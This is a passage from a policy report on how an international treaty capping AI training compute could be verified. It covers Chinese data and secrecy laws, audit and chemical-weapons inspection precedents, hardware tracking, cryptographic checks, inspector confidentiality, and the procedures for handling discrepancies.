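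The Chinese government has long had easy access to companies, through powers that international inspectors don't have. *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues, 1993) surveyed scholars from 18 countries on how chemical inspections would fit their law. It lists China, along with Germany, Greece and Iran, among the states where officials don't ordinarily need a warrant for an administrative inspection. China is also listed among those whose courts may not review a treaty after ratification. The survey is old, but China has since given its officials more powers. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must hand over data that the police or state security need for national security or a criminal investigation.

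### Data that may not leave

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. DigiChina's English text, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), lists a fine of up to 1 million yuan for breaking this rule, or up to 5 million (roughly $700,000) if the consequences are serious. Such a fine is trivial for Alibaba, but in serious cases the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, and fine the responsible managers personally.

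Article 36 would probably apply to an American official who asked for training logs, but it is less clear whether it would apply to an international verification body, which belongs to no single country. The article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A compute treaty could therefore provide the legal basis for approval, and its drafters should state this explicitly in the text.

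A second restriction applies no matter who receives the data. Ministries and regions draw up catalogues of "important data", which companies may send abroad only under special rules. The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). An inventory of the country's AI chips could plausibly count as important data, or even as "core" data, which the state protects more strictly.

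These rules suit some inspection methods better than others. Cankaya's trusted clusters would send out only results, but network taps would send hashes abroad continually. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, so the hashes would probably need approval too.

### Secrecy and espionage

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, covers matters of national security and interest that officials have classified, which can include economic development, science and technology. The revised law requires officials to guard against leaks from combining data, so a national table of chips could be secret even if each company's figure was not. Government bodies must also protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. The secrecy administration settles disputes over whether something is a state secret.

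The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in April 2023, creates a risk for the people inspectors want to interview. Its definition of espionage now includes illegally providing foreigners with documents, data or other items related to national security and interests, even if they are not classified. The law does not define those interests. A state-approved inspection would not be illegal, but an engineer who volunteered a log outside the agreed list could face serious penalties. The month before the revision, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees.

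Staff interviews and whistleblowing would therefore be of little use for verification in China unless both the treaty and Chinese law protected anyone who answered an inspector's questions.

### The audit inspections

Foreign inspectors have gained access to Chinese firms' confidential records in one important case. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but its *Fact Sheet* (2022) says that access in mainland China and Hong Kong had been obstructed for more than a decade.

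According to The Accountant, China justified this by citing its secrecy and national-security laws, which limited foreigners' access to audit papers, and a rule that companies keep their business records in the country. The board considered China's position an obstacle to inspecting "all, or nearly all" of the registered firms there, according to Compliance Week. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding in 2013, but negotiations continued for years (Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials*, 2022).

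American investors lost a lot of money to accounting frauds at Chinese companies, including the coffee chain Luckin. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban companies from trading on American markets if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that China was obstructing inspections of their auditors. The board made its first such finding in 2021. About $1.5 trillion of securities were at risk, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022).

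Thomson Reuters' *House Democrat Presses Chinese Ambassador on PCAOB Audit Inspection Deal* describes what divided the negotiators: redactions, the choice of audits, and access to staff and papers. The protocol they signed on 26 August 2022 dealt with each of these. In December, the PCAOB (2022) reported on how China had carried it out:

| Issue | Promise in the protocol | What the PCAOB reported |
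|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting China | It chose two firms and eight audits without advance notice, including audits of large state-owned enterprises |
| Redactions | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Inspectors saw unredacted papers and kept what they needed |
| Staff | Inspectors can interview everyone who worked on an audit | They had direct access to all of them |

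China's securities regulator described the same arrangement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain papers through the Chinese side and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true, so China could tell its public that it supervised the inspections, and the PCAOB could tell Congress that nobody had withheld anything.

The first inspections took place in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. More than 30 PCAOB staff, over twice the usual team size, spent nine weeks there inspecting KPMG Huazhen, from the mainland, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post noted that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

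Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits they reviewed and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to The Accountant. The PCAOB said such results were normal for first inspections. The findings also suggest that the inspectors were not given a sanitized selection of audits.

The most sensitive companies could also avoid future inspections of their auditors by giving up their American listings. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. But a company bound by a compute cap would have no lawful way to opt out.

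In December 2022 the PCAOB found that it had full access, which restarted the three-year countdown to delisting (Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*). Congress then cut the period to two years, which Bloomberg's *US Speeds Up Timeline in China Firms Delisting Threat* described as a way to keep up the pressure.

Access has continued, though American politicians remain suspicious. Two Republican committee chairmen complained of significant gaps in transparency in July 2025 (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB*). In February 2026, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, said Chinese auditors would be one of the board's main issues (Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*).

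In October 2026, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first such visit by a head of the board. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side said it had not lowered its standards and that cooperation still depended on complete access.

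### Whether a compute treaty would have similar leverage

Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB in 2022, gave the credit for access to the threat of delisting. She was praising the politicians who had passed the law, but the timing supports her. China had refused for more than a decade, and it agreed 20 months after the Act. Three other things probably helped:

- The penalty was automatic, so Chinese negotiators could not hope to talk an American official out of it.
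- China could end the threat by complying.
- Audit papers are mostly about money, and the Chinese government could live with foreigners reading them.

The nearest equivalent for a compute treaty would be access to advanced chips. Chinese developers' reliance on rented foreign data centres suggests Washington has something valuable to offer. But the United States restricts chips to slow China down, and an inspection that found no violations would not change that aim. If China expects the restrictions to stay whatever it does, the restrictions give it no reason to admit inspectors. American leverage will also shrink as Huawei and others make better chips.

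Reciprocity may work better, because a compute treaty would let China check on American companies that have far more computing power than Chinese ones, whereas the audit inspections gave it no new access to American firms. But the offer would be worth very little if American law let the president reject every Chinese inspector.

Technology companies may also be more guarded than accountants. In July 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first visit to China since 2019. World Journal's *暌違7年的中國行結束 USCC：致力每年至少一次訪華* reported that the commission could not meet some of the technology companies it had asked to see. The commission had no right to inspect anything, and it had recently recommended tighter export controls and more sanctions, so the companies had good reason to decline. 王's *The Uninvited Inspectors* (2026), a commentary published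 on the state-run China Economic Net, emphasized those recommendations.

### Chemical plants and monitoring stations

China has long admitted international inspectors to its chemical industry. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the Arms Control Association, an American research group, says the OPCW had carried out more than 400 inspections there by 2016. That is about 21 a year. The total includes visits to commercial plants, former weapons facilities and munitions that Japan abandoned in the Second World War.

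These inspections show that China can organise regular access by foreigners to industrial sites, but they are a weaker guide to how it would treat data centres. Makers of ordinary industrial chemicals have secrets, but the Chinese government does not regard their whole industry as a contest with the United States. Monthly visits to just two AI companies would also require 24 inspections a year, more than China has been receiving in total.

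China has accepted permanent monitoring equipment too. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, it agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, which are run by Chinese staff, monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and are meant to send data to Vienna. The first station was not internationally certified until December 2016, 20 years after the treaty opened for signature. This precedent suggests that China might accept similar equipment for verifying compute limits, but that getting it certified could take many years.

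### The Nvidia summons

China's internet regulator has raised security concerns about location tracking in American chips. On 31 July 2025 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. It cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches.

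The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and it may have wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. But its suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed location tracking for chips. The timed-reply check on a chip's location requires a similar function in the chip.

A treaty might reduce the suspicion by relying on devices that measure computing but can't control it. A power meter outside the computer hall can't switch anything off, and Chinese engineers could build it to an agreed design. A counter inside an American chip, which can also halt the chip when its allowance runs out, is almost exactly what the regulator said it feared. Drafters who want China's agreement should probably give up remote shut-off.

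### What Chinese officials and scholars say

The Chinese government supports international AI governance in general terms, but it has not endorsed a training cap or inspections to enforce one. On 14 September 2026, Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about American calls to slow frontier development. According to The Indian Express, the spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, an analyst the newspaper interviewed, thinks the spokesman was responding to how the Americans framed the issue, not judging any particular mechanism. Dario Amodei had combined his proposal with calls to block chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive consequences of such proposals as well as their safety benefits.

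In September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and several Chinese colleagues signed a statement with Western researchers in Venice, calling for research on verification methods that protect private information. Such methods might one day let states check each other's declarations of significant training runs. The signatories spoke for themselves, but the statement shows that the idea is respectable among Chinese experts.

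China's record on other weapons does not suggest that it opposes verification in principle. It has called for a binding agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons. The United States rejected a draft of such an agreement in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets. In the nuclear test-ban negotiations, China objected to letting foreign intelligence trigger inspections. The final treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve each inspection. China would probably want a similar safeguard against American accusations about a data centre.

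### The approvals an inspection would need

No Chinese law says who would approve an inspection of an AI cluster. The decision-makers below are guesses based on what each body does now:

| Approval | Probable decision-maker | What the treaty could settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification, and a regulation on entry | The legislature's Standing Committee and the State Council | Notice periods and the duty of private companies to admit inspectors |
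| Inspectors and visas | Foreign Ministry and security services | A standing list of inspectors, with a deadline for objections |
| Equipment | Customs and the Cyberspace Administration | Approved designs, which China may examine |
| Secrecy clearance for the site | Secrecy administration, and the military where it is involved | A list of closed rooms and the chips in each |
| Release of records | Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry | Permanent approval for named types of record and for test results |
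| Access to code or weights, if they are controlled technology | Ministry of Commerce | Examination only inside the data centre |

The system would fail if inspectors had to obtain these approvals again for each visit. Six week-long decisions made one after another would take 42 days, long enough for a tenth of the example firm's chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this delay by having members accept a list of inspectors in advance and issue them visas valid for at least two years.

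### Telling secrecy from concealment

China might close part of a site because that part contains military work or a forbidden training run. Inspectors would hear the same explanation in both cases, so they would need other evidence to tell which it was.

The most useful fact about a room that inspectors can't enter is how many chips it holds. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could safely leave the room closed if the cap were that high. A room with 100,000 would need 29 days. Inspectors who can't enter can still check whether the power supply and cooling fit the declared number of chips, and whether the room's network links would let those chips join a larger run elsewhere.

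Inspectors could infer little from the refusal if China had listed the room as closed when it joined the treaty. They should be more suspicious if the room became secret only after they had picked it, or if China offered no alternative, such as letting in inspectors from a third country or re-running a sample of the work on a trusted cluster that China controls.

How strongly a refusal suggests a violation also depends on how often honest sites refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of sites hide a violation and that 60% of those refuse entry. The chance that a refusing site is hiding a violation is then about 20% if 5% of honest sites also refuse, but about 4% if 30% do. A state that constantly claims secrecy can therefore hide a violation among its routine refusals.

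The audit protocol solved this problem by allowing no refusals, even honest ones. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*, it did not permit China to withhold or redact information in audit documents "for any reason". Any redaction would have counted as obstruction, so inspectors would not have had to guess what it covered. No government would accept that rule for every data centre, but one might accept it for all sites except a short list of military and intelligence clusters agreed in advance.

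## How inspectors can learn enough without learning trade secrets

Even in a data centre that no government closes, inspectors will work close to things the company wants to keep from everyone else. Each check exposes different secrets. The last column of the table is a guess, based on what each party could do with the information:

| What the company could lose | Checks that would expose it | Who would probably gain most |
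|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Re-running pieces of a training run, which requires checkpoints | A rival state, which could run the model or give it to its own firms |
| Training methods | Re-running, which also requires code, data and settings; staff interviews | A rival firm, which could use an idea without leaving a trace |
| Cluster design | Walking through the halls; registers of network links; taps and fast power meters | A rival firm building its own cluster, or a rival state looking for weak points |
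| Customer data | Network taps; re-running the answers a model gave to customers | The company's own government, which might otherwise need a warrant |
| Timing of projects | Advance notice of runs; power readings; frequent reports of totals | Rival firms, and investors |

Weights are probably the most valuable item, but their size makes them easier to protect than ideas. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8×10^12 bits. Cankaya's defences aim to limit leaks through hidden channels out of a data centre to less than a few thousand bits a second. At 3,000 bits a second, a spy would need about 85 years to extract the model. A 1,000-character paragraph explaining a better training method would take less than three seconds, or an inspector could simply remember it.

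### Covering what inspectors don't need to see

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits. The British developed its techniques in anticipation of intrusive arms-control inspections, according to *Constitutional & Policy Issues Regarding Domestic U.S. Enforcement* (Wingfield and Coyne, 2002). Inspectors enter the site, but the host may restrict what they see. The inspectors should be able to confirm that nothing forbidden is happening without necessarily learning what the host is doing.

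The Chemical Weapons Convention lists measures the host may take, and most would work in a data centre. A visit to count chips might go like this:

1. The company removes sensitive papers, logs off its computers, and covers screens and any labels that show what each rack is doing.
2. Inspectors choose a share of the rows at random, perhaps 20 out of 400. The convention allows this kind of random selection for buildings and for what is inside them.
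3. Escorts lead the inspectors to those rows, where they read the serial numbers through gaps in the covers.
4. If the company cannot open a row, it offers other evidence, such as photographs or records. In exceptional cases it may admit a single inspector.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that advises American sites on inspections, also suggests shutting down or moving very sensitive operations before inspectors arrive. A verification body should be reluctant to allow this, because a company could do the same to hide a forbidden training run.

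Wingfield and Coyne point out that the convention does not forbid a host from misleading inspectors about matters unrelated to the treaty. A chemical company could plant false clues about a secret process, which would fool only an inspector who was spying. An AI company would be unwise to try this, because false details about a training run could look like a false declaration.

Managed access works well for counting chips but helps little with re-running a training segment, because that check requires the actual weights and code.

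### Letting a machine see the secrets

Nuclear disarmament researchers faced a similar problem. Inspectors wanted to confirm that an object was a real warhead, but its owner could not let them see the design. The researchers proposed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. The trusted clusters that Cankaya would place inside a company's data centre apply this idea to training records.

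The company may suspect that such a device leaks secrets, and the verification body may suspect that it shows green whatever happens. They could vet the device together, as Baker and colleagues suggest for network taps. But Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts its own electronics, and the two sides jointly inspect only simple parts such as optical splitters. A splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which copy a beam of light without any software. A hash from a network tap would leave the building in four steps:

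1. The verification body's tap computes the hash and sends it down an optical fibre.
2. A splitter gives the company a copy. The company computes the hash again from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap had added anything.
3. The company's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a random moment. This removes any message hidden in the light or its timing.
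4. Another splitter returns a copy to the verification body's device, which checks that the company has not altered the hash.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster.

A dishonest device could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The comparison then fails and no result leaves the building, but the missing result conveys one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

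### One question to the example firm

Suppose the verification body asks the firm with a million H100-equivalents one question at the end of a 90-day quarter: did any run exceed 10^27 FLOP? Both sides have agreed that the total for a run includes the computation behind the weights it started from. The firm loads its records into the trusted clusters, with these invented figures:

| What goes in | Value |
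|---|---|
| Most computation the declared chips could have done in the quarter | 3.1×10^27 FLOP |
| Largest total behind any declared model | 6×10^26 FLOP |
| Unexplained chip-hours, including any carried over | 86 million, or 1.2×10^26 FLOP |
| Records of randomly chosen segments | Checkpoints, data, code and settings |

The program first checks the records against the hashes that the firm deposited during the quarter, then re-runs the chosen segments. Next it assumes the worst case, in which all the unexplained computation went into the largest model. That would bring the model's total to 7.2×10^26 FLOP, still below the ceiling. The clusters check that their results match, then release the word "no".

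The check must allow a third answer, "cannot confirm". In this example, inspectors would give that answer once the unexplained work passed 4×10^26 FLOP, or about 13% of the quarter's chip-hours. A secret run starting from scratch would need almost a third of the chip-hours to exceed the limit. The threshold is lower than that because the firm could have used the unexplained hours to continue training a model it had already declared.

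A single "no" reveals very little, but if the verification body may change the question, it can learn much more from a series of answers. It could ask whether any run exceeded 5×10^26 FLOP, then, if the answer is yes, whether any exceeded 7.5×10^26, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten answers would give the size of the largest run to within about 10^24 FLOP.

Daily answers would also reveal a run's timing. Suppose a run passes 10^26 FLOP on one day and 2×10^26 FLOP 29 days later. If its speed is steady, it is using about 100,000 H100-equivalents and started about 29 days before it passed 10^26 FLOP. A competitor who knew this could make a good guess at when the new model would be ready.

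The treaty should therefore fix the question, the compute ceiling and the dates for answering. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, monthly answers would be about frequent enough, given the firm's maximum computing speed. A compliant firm would answer "no" every month, whatever it was working on.

The notices that companies file before large runs would probably reveal more than these answers. A company could deposit only a hash of each notice, and send a hash every week whether or not it had a run to announce. Inspectors would later choose some of the hashes and have the company open them inside the trusted clusters. This would suit a treaty that only capped compute, but not MIRI's draft, which requires inspectors to approve each large run before it starts.

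### Why access can be dangerous to give

Protecting commercial secrets is part of a wider problem in arms control, which is that inspections can reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this problem to explain why rivals keep arming when an agreement could spare both of them the cost. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain it, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. Monitoring has to make cheating likely enough to be discovered without giving the monitoring state too great a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

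Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that wants to stop it. If the first state admits no inspectors, an agreement is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the two states' combined gain from avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the cheating state can lose. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. W is the value to the cheating state of a conflict once it has armed, V is what it gets if the agreement collapses, and k is the cost of the attempt. The model multiplies gains in the next period by δ, a number just below 1, because they count for slightly less than gains today.

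For example, suppose S = 10, W − V = 30, λ = 10% and k = 1, and ignore the discount. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 2 and an expected loss of 1 + 9τ, so the agreement holds only if τ is at least 11%. If satellites and spies achieve a τ of only 5%, the state has to admit inspectors to make the agreement credible. But in the model, the inspectors may also learn things that would help the other side in a conflict. If they learn enough, the other side may prefer to break the agreement and use its new advantage.

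Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that after the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage.

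A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see what its chips are computing. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley (2026) uses their comparison of missiles with biological weapons in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security website War on the Rocks. A missile silo is easy to recognise from above, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Daley puts AI clusters between the two. While checking a training run, inspectors might learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

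The theory is about military power, so it applies to a trade secret only if losing the secret would change the balance between states. This is likely for weights and training methods, because Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a strategic contest. It is less likely for a customer's medical records, though these need protection for other reasons. The country that is ahead has more to lose, so the United States may well find inspections harder to accept than its legal arguments suggest.

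### Separating the signal from everything else

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the compliance result should be technically and institutionally separable from everything else the monitoring equipment can collect. The company would then not have to rely on inspectors to ignore what they notice. The technical body would have to specify what each device could reveal beyond the agreed result and limit how long anyone kept the data. It would also test whether information could leak through repeated questions, or through combining the answers with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications. The inspected party would get a record of what happened to its information, which it could audit.

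Daley warns that better analysis can make the conflict worse. A program that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at working out a laboratory's schedule from harmless data, and a rival can store the data and analyse it later with better programs. A government that fears this will supply less data. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so its rival will demand more access.

A similar dispute arose over nuclear testing in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept rather than conclusions from seismic data. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

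Daley is writing about an agreement to declare large training runs, which is less demanding than a cap on training compute. He conjectures that filterability could be achieved against a hostile state, and says his measures would slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

### What cryptography can do so far

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic because programs can do some of the inspecting. A human inspector cannot help noticing and remembering things, but a program can be written to release only specific information. Both sides can read the code beforehand, confirm that the same code is running on the right data, and see only the result. On this view, they largely don't have to choose between assurance and secrecy for anything a computer can check.

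In at least one practical demonstration, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic to show how organisations could inspect code together and run it on private data from more than one of them. Each kept its data hidden from the others. Keeping data hidden also protects the examiner, who may have secret tests that the company should not be able to prepare for. Harack thinks the method could be used at scale today.

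Existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but Harack would not rely on it against a serious attack by the United States or China. Protecting state secrets would take a very secure data centre overseen by both sides, and a few more years of research and engineering. Ansari concludes that the version on Nvidia's H100 is better suited to checks on a single chip than to certifying a whole frontier training run.

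Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for a secure room. A company could prove, for example, that its declared training procedure produced a particular set of weights and used less than 10^27 FLOP, without disclosing the weights or the procedure. The main obstacle has been the computation needed to produce these proofs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) presents a scheme for frontier training and argues that companies will accept it only if the extra computation stays below a tenth of the computation used for training. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until they mature.

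Nobody has publicly tested any of these methods on a full frontier run while a hostile state tried to break in. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which Daley counts as progress but not as evidence that a whole regime would be safe. A proof covers only the declared run, so inspectors would still have to count chips and measure power, and both reveal something about the cluster. Cryptography therefore seems more likely to protect weights and training methods, which matter most to the companies, than to hide the cluster's design or level of activity.

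### What happened to chemical companies' secrets

The Confidentiality Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) limits the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to the minimum information it needs to do its work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. If somebody appears to have broken the rules, the director-general investigates and can lift an employee's immunity from prosecution. A special commission can settle disputes between states, but the OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose.

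The US Congress did not think this was enough. The U.S. Code provides for compensation, sanctions on inspectors and foreign governments, and up to five years in prison for deliberately disclosing protected business information, including by OPCW employees. The sanctions include freezing property and cutting off loans from American banks. If an inspector's wilful disclosure leads to a successful claim against the United States, the inspector and their spouse and young children are permanently barred from getting American visas. The Senate also decided that the United States should withhold half of its annual dues if the OPCW neither makes the offender available for a lawsuit nor compensates the company in some other way.

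All these penalties require establishing who leaked the information. In compensation cases, American judges must consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That may be useful evidence of a leak when the secret is an unusual chemical process, but it is much weaker evidence when the secret is an AI training method.

There is no well-known case of an OPCW inspector stealing an American company's secret. In 2002, Wingfield and Coyne wrote that nobody had yet tested the Senate's procedure for leaks. The law, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, still requires the president's annual report to Congress to name anyone who claims such a loss. But part of the report is classified, and a company may never notice a theft or prefer not to publicise it. The record is mildly reassuring at best, partly because an inspector at a chemical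 plant rarely sees anything as valuable as a frontier model's training code.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft. The US government argued that the protocol would not reliably catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information, which would mean it failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

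American drug companies had lobbied against the visits, and their trade association, PhRMA, wanted inspectors to come only when there was specific evidence of a violation, not routinely. The chemical industry had supported the convention on chemical weapons, but a drug company may have more to lose from an inspection because its business can depend on one strain of microbe or one production process. Critics also argued that an inspection sensitive enough to find an illegal organism would reveal the characteristics of a legal but secret one, and Wingfield and Coyne consider this argument valid. Their answer was a test that gives an immediate yes or no and leaves no sample to study later. Researchers now propose something similar for AI.

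Britain and several other countries held trial inspections at drug and biotechnology plants during the 1990s. They generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets while letting inspectors learn something useful. The trials took place at cooperative sites, often with inspectors from friendly countries, so they are better evidence that an honest company can protect its secrets than that inspectors could catch a dishonest one.

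Trade secrets were only part of the reason for the failure. Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls. The United States wanted to protect its research on defences against biological attack, while some developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biotechnology. Sceptics also had historical reasons for doubt. The Soviet Union had kept a huge weapons programme after signing the convention, and inspectors had failed to detect Iraq's programme despite having more intrusive powers than the protocol would have given them.

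An AI treaty would face similar opposition if companies first saw the inspection methods in a finished draft. Daley suggests that states and companies test the methods together before governments settle their positions. In the nuclear case, a group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the test-ban treaty. Tests for AI would need much shorter cycles, and they would need to include one team trying to steal secrets and another trying to hide a training run.

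### Inspectors who may leave for a competitor

International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Someone qualified to judge whether a training log is genuine would usually be qualified to work for the laboratory that produced it. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experienced people as a result. Under a similar limit at a compute verification body, every inspector would eventually return to the job market, often with knowledge of several competing companies.

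Higher pay would help with recruitment and would not be expensive by this industry's standards. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, roughly the price of 1,600 H100s in 2025. But that salary would only match the bottom of the industry's range, and good pay does not stop people from leaving.

The obvious rule is to bar inspectors from working for an AI company for a set period after they leave. The verification body would have to pay them while they wait, since few engineers would otherwise accept the job. The treaty and national laws would also have to make the rule enforceable. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, generally refuses to enforce private agreements not to work for a competitor. After a year, knowledge of a company's schedule would be worthless, but knowledge of a good training method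 might still be valuable.

It would be safer to keep inspectors from learning a company's methods at all. The people who count chips and check seals don't need expertise in AI, and the engineers who write the re-running program never need to see a company's data. But when a re-run fails, someone may have to look at the code to find out why. The verification body could reserve that work for a few people on long contracts, who would do it only inside the company's building with company staff present.

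## What happens when the figures do not match or access is refused

When a re-run fails or a count finds fewer chips than expected, inspectors will not know at first whether they have found a clerical error or a forbidden training run. Most discrepancies will be innocent, so the procedure should begin with simple questions. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating the suspicious site, then using checks more intrusive than the treaty normally allows.

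A compute treaty could turn this into five steps. The deadlines for the corrected declaration and the managed visit are suggestions, and the others follow the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC):

| Step | Who decides | Deadline | Honest error | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the company through its government | The verification body's staff | One day to forward, ten days to answer | Another party's records confirm the explanation | The explanation changes, or nobody else can confirm it |
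| Corrected declaration | The company, through its government | The same ten days | One entry changes and the books balance | The correction opens a new gap elsewhere |
| Managed visit | The verification body's staff | One week | The chips are where the corrected figures put them | Equipment has just moved, or logs do not match their hashes |
| Challenge inspection | Any member state, unless the Executive Council stops it | Access about 39 hours after notice at a declared site, five days elsewhere | The site does what its owner said | Delay, missing logs or refusal |
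| Formal finding | The Executive Council | After a final report, due within 30 days of the inspection | No breach, perhaps with advice on record-keeping | A breach, or "cannot confirm" if access fell short |

Suppose inspectors cannot find 8,000 of the example firm's H100-equivalents, as in the chip balance earlier. An honest firm might find that it had returned them to the manufacturer for repair without recording it, and the manufacturer's records would list their serial numbers. A firm that had moved the chips to a hidden site could give the same explanation only if the manufacturer lied as well.

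Honest firms can also fail a check because inspectors overestimate the firms' computing efficiency. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors who estimate computation from power use may assume very efficient chips so that they don't underestimate a cheating firm's computation. If they assumed 50% utilisation and the example firm achieved only 40%, about 7.8×10^26 FLOP would seem to be missing from a 90-day quarter, enough for nearly eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Baker and colleagues propose assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping companies reach it.

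Companies should be free to correct their declarations without penalty until inspectors select the site. But a company could deliberately make several small errors and use the undeclared compute together for one training run. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for ambiguous violations to deter this.

The query follows Article IX of the CWC, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A member state asks the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, to obtain an explanation from another member. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, the other state must answer within ten days, and the Council must pass the answer back within another 24 hours, so one round can take 12 days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may appoint experts to examine the evidence. If the matter is still unresolved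 after 60 days, the state that asked can request a special session of all the members.

States use this procedure. France submitted a joint request with other members on 5 March 2026 and was still writing to the Council about it 60 days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The United States has federal regulations for passing such questions to companies, under the heading *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention; Challenge Inspection Procedures*.

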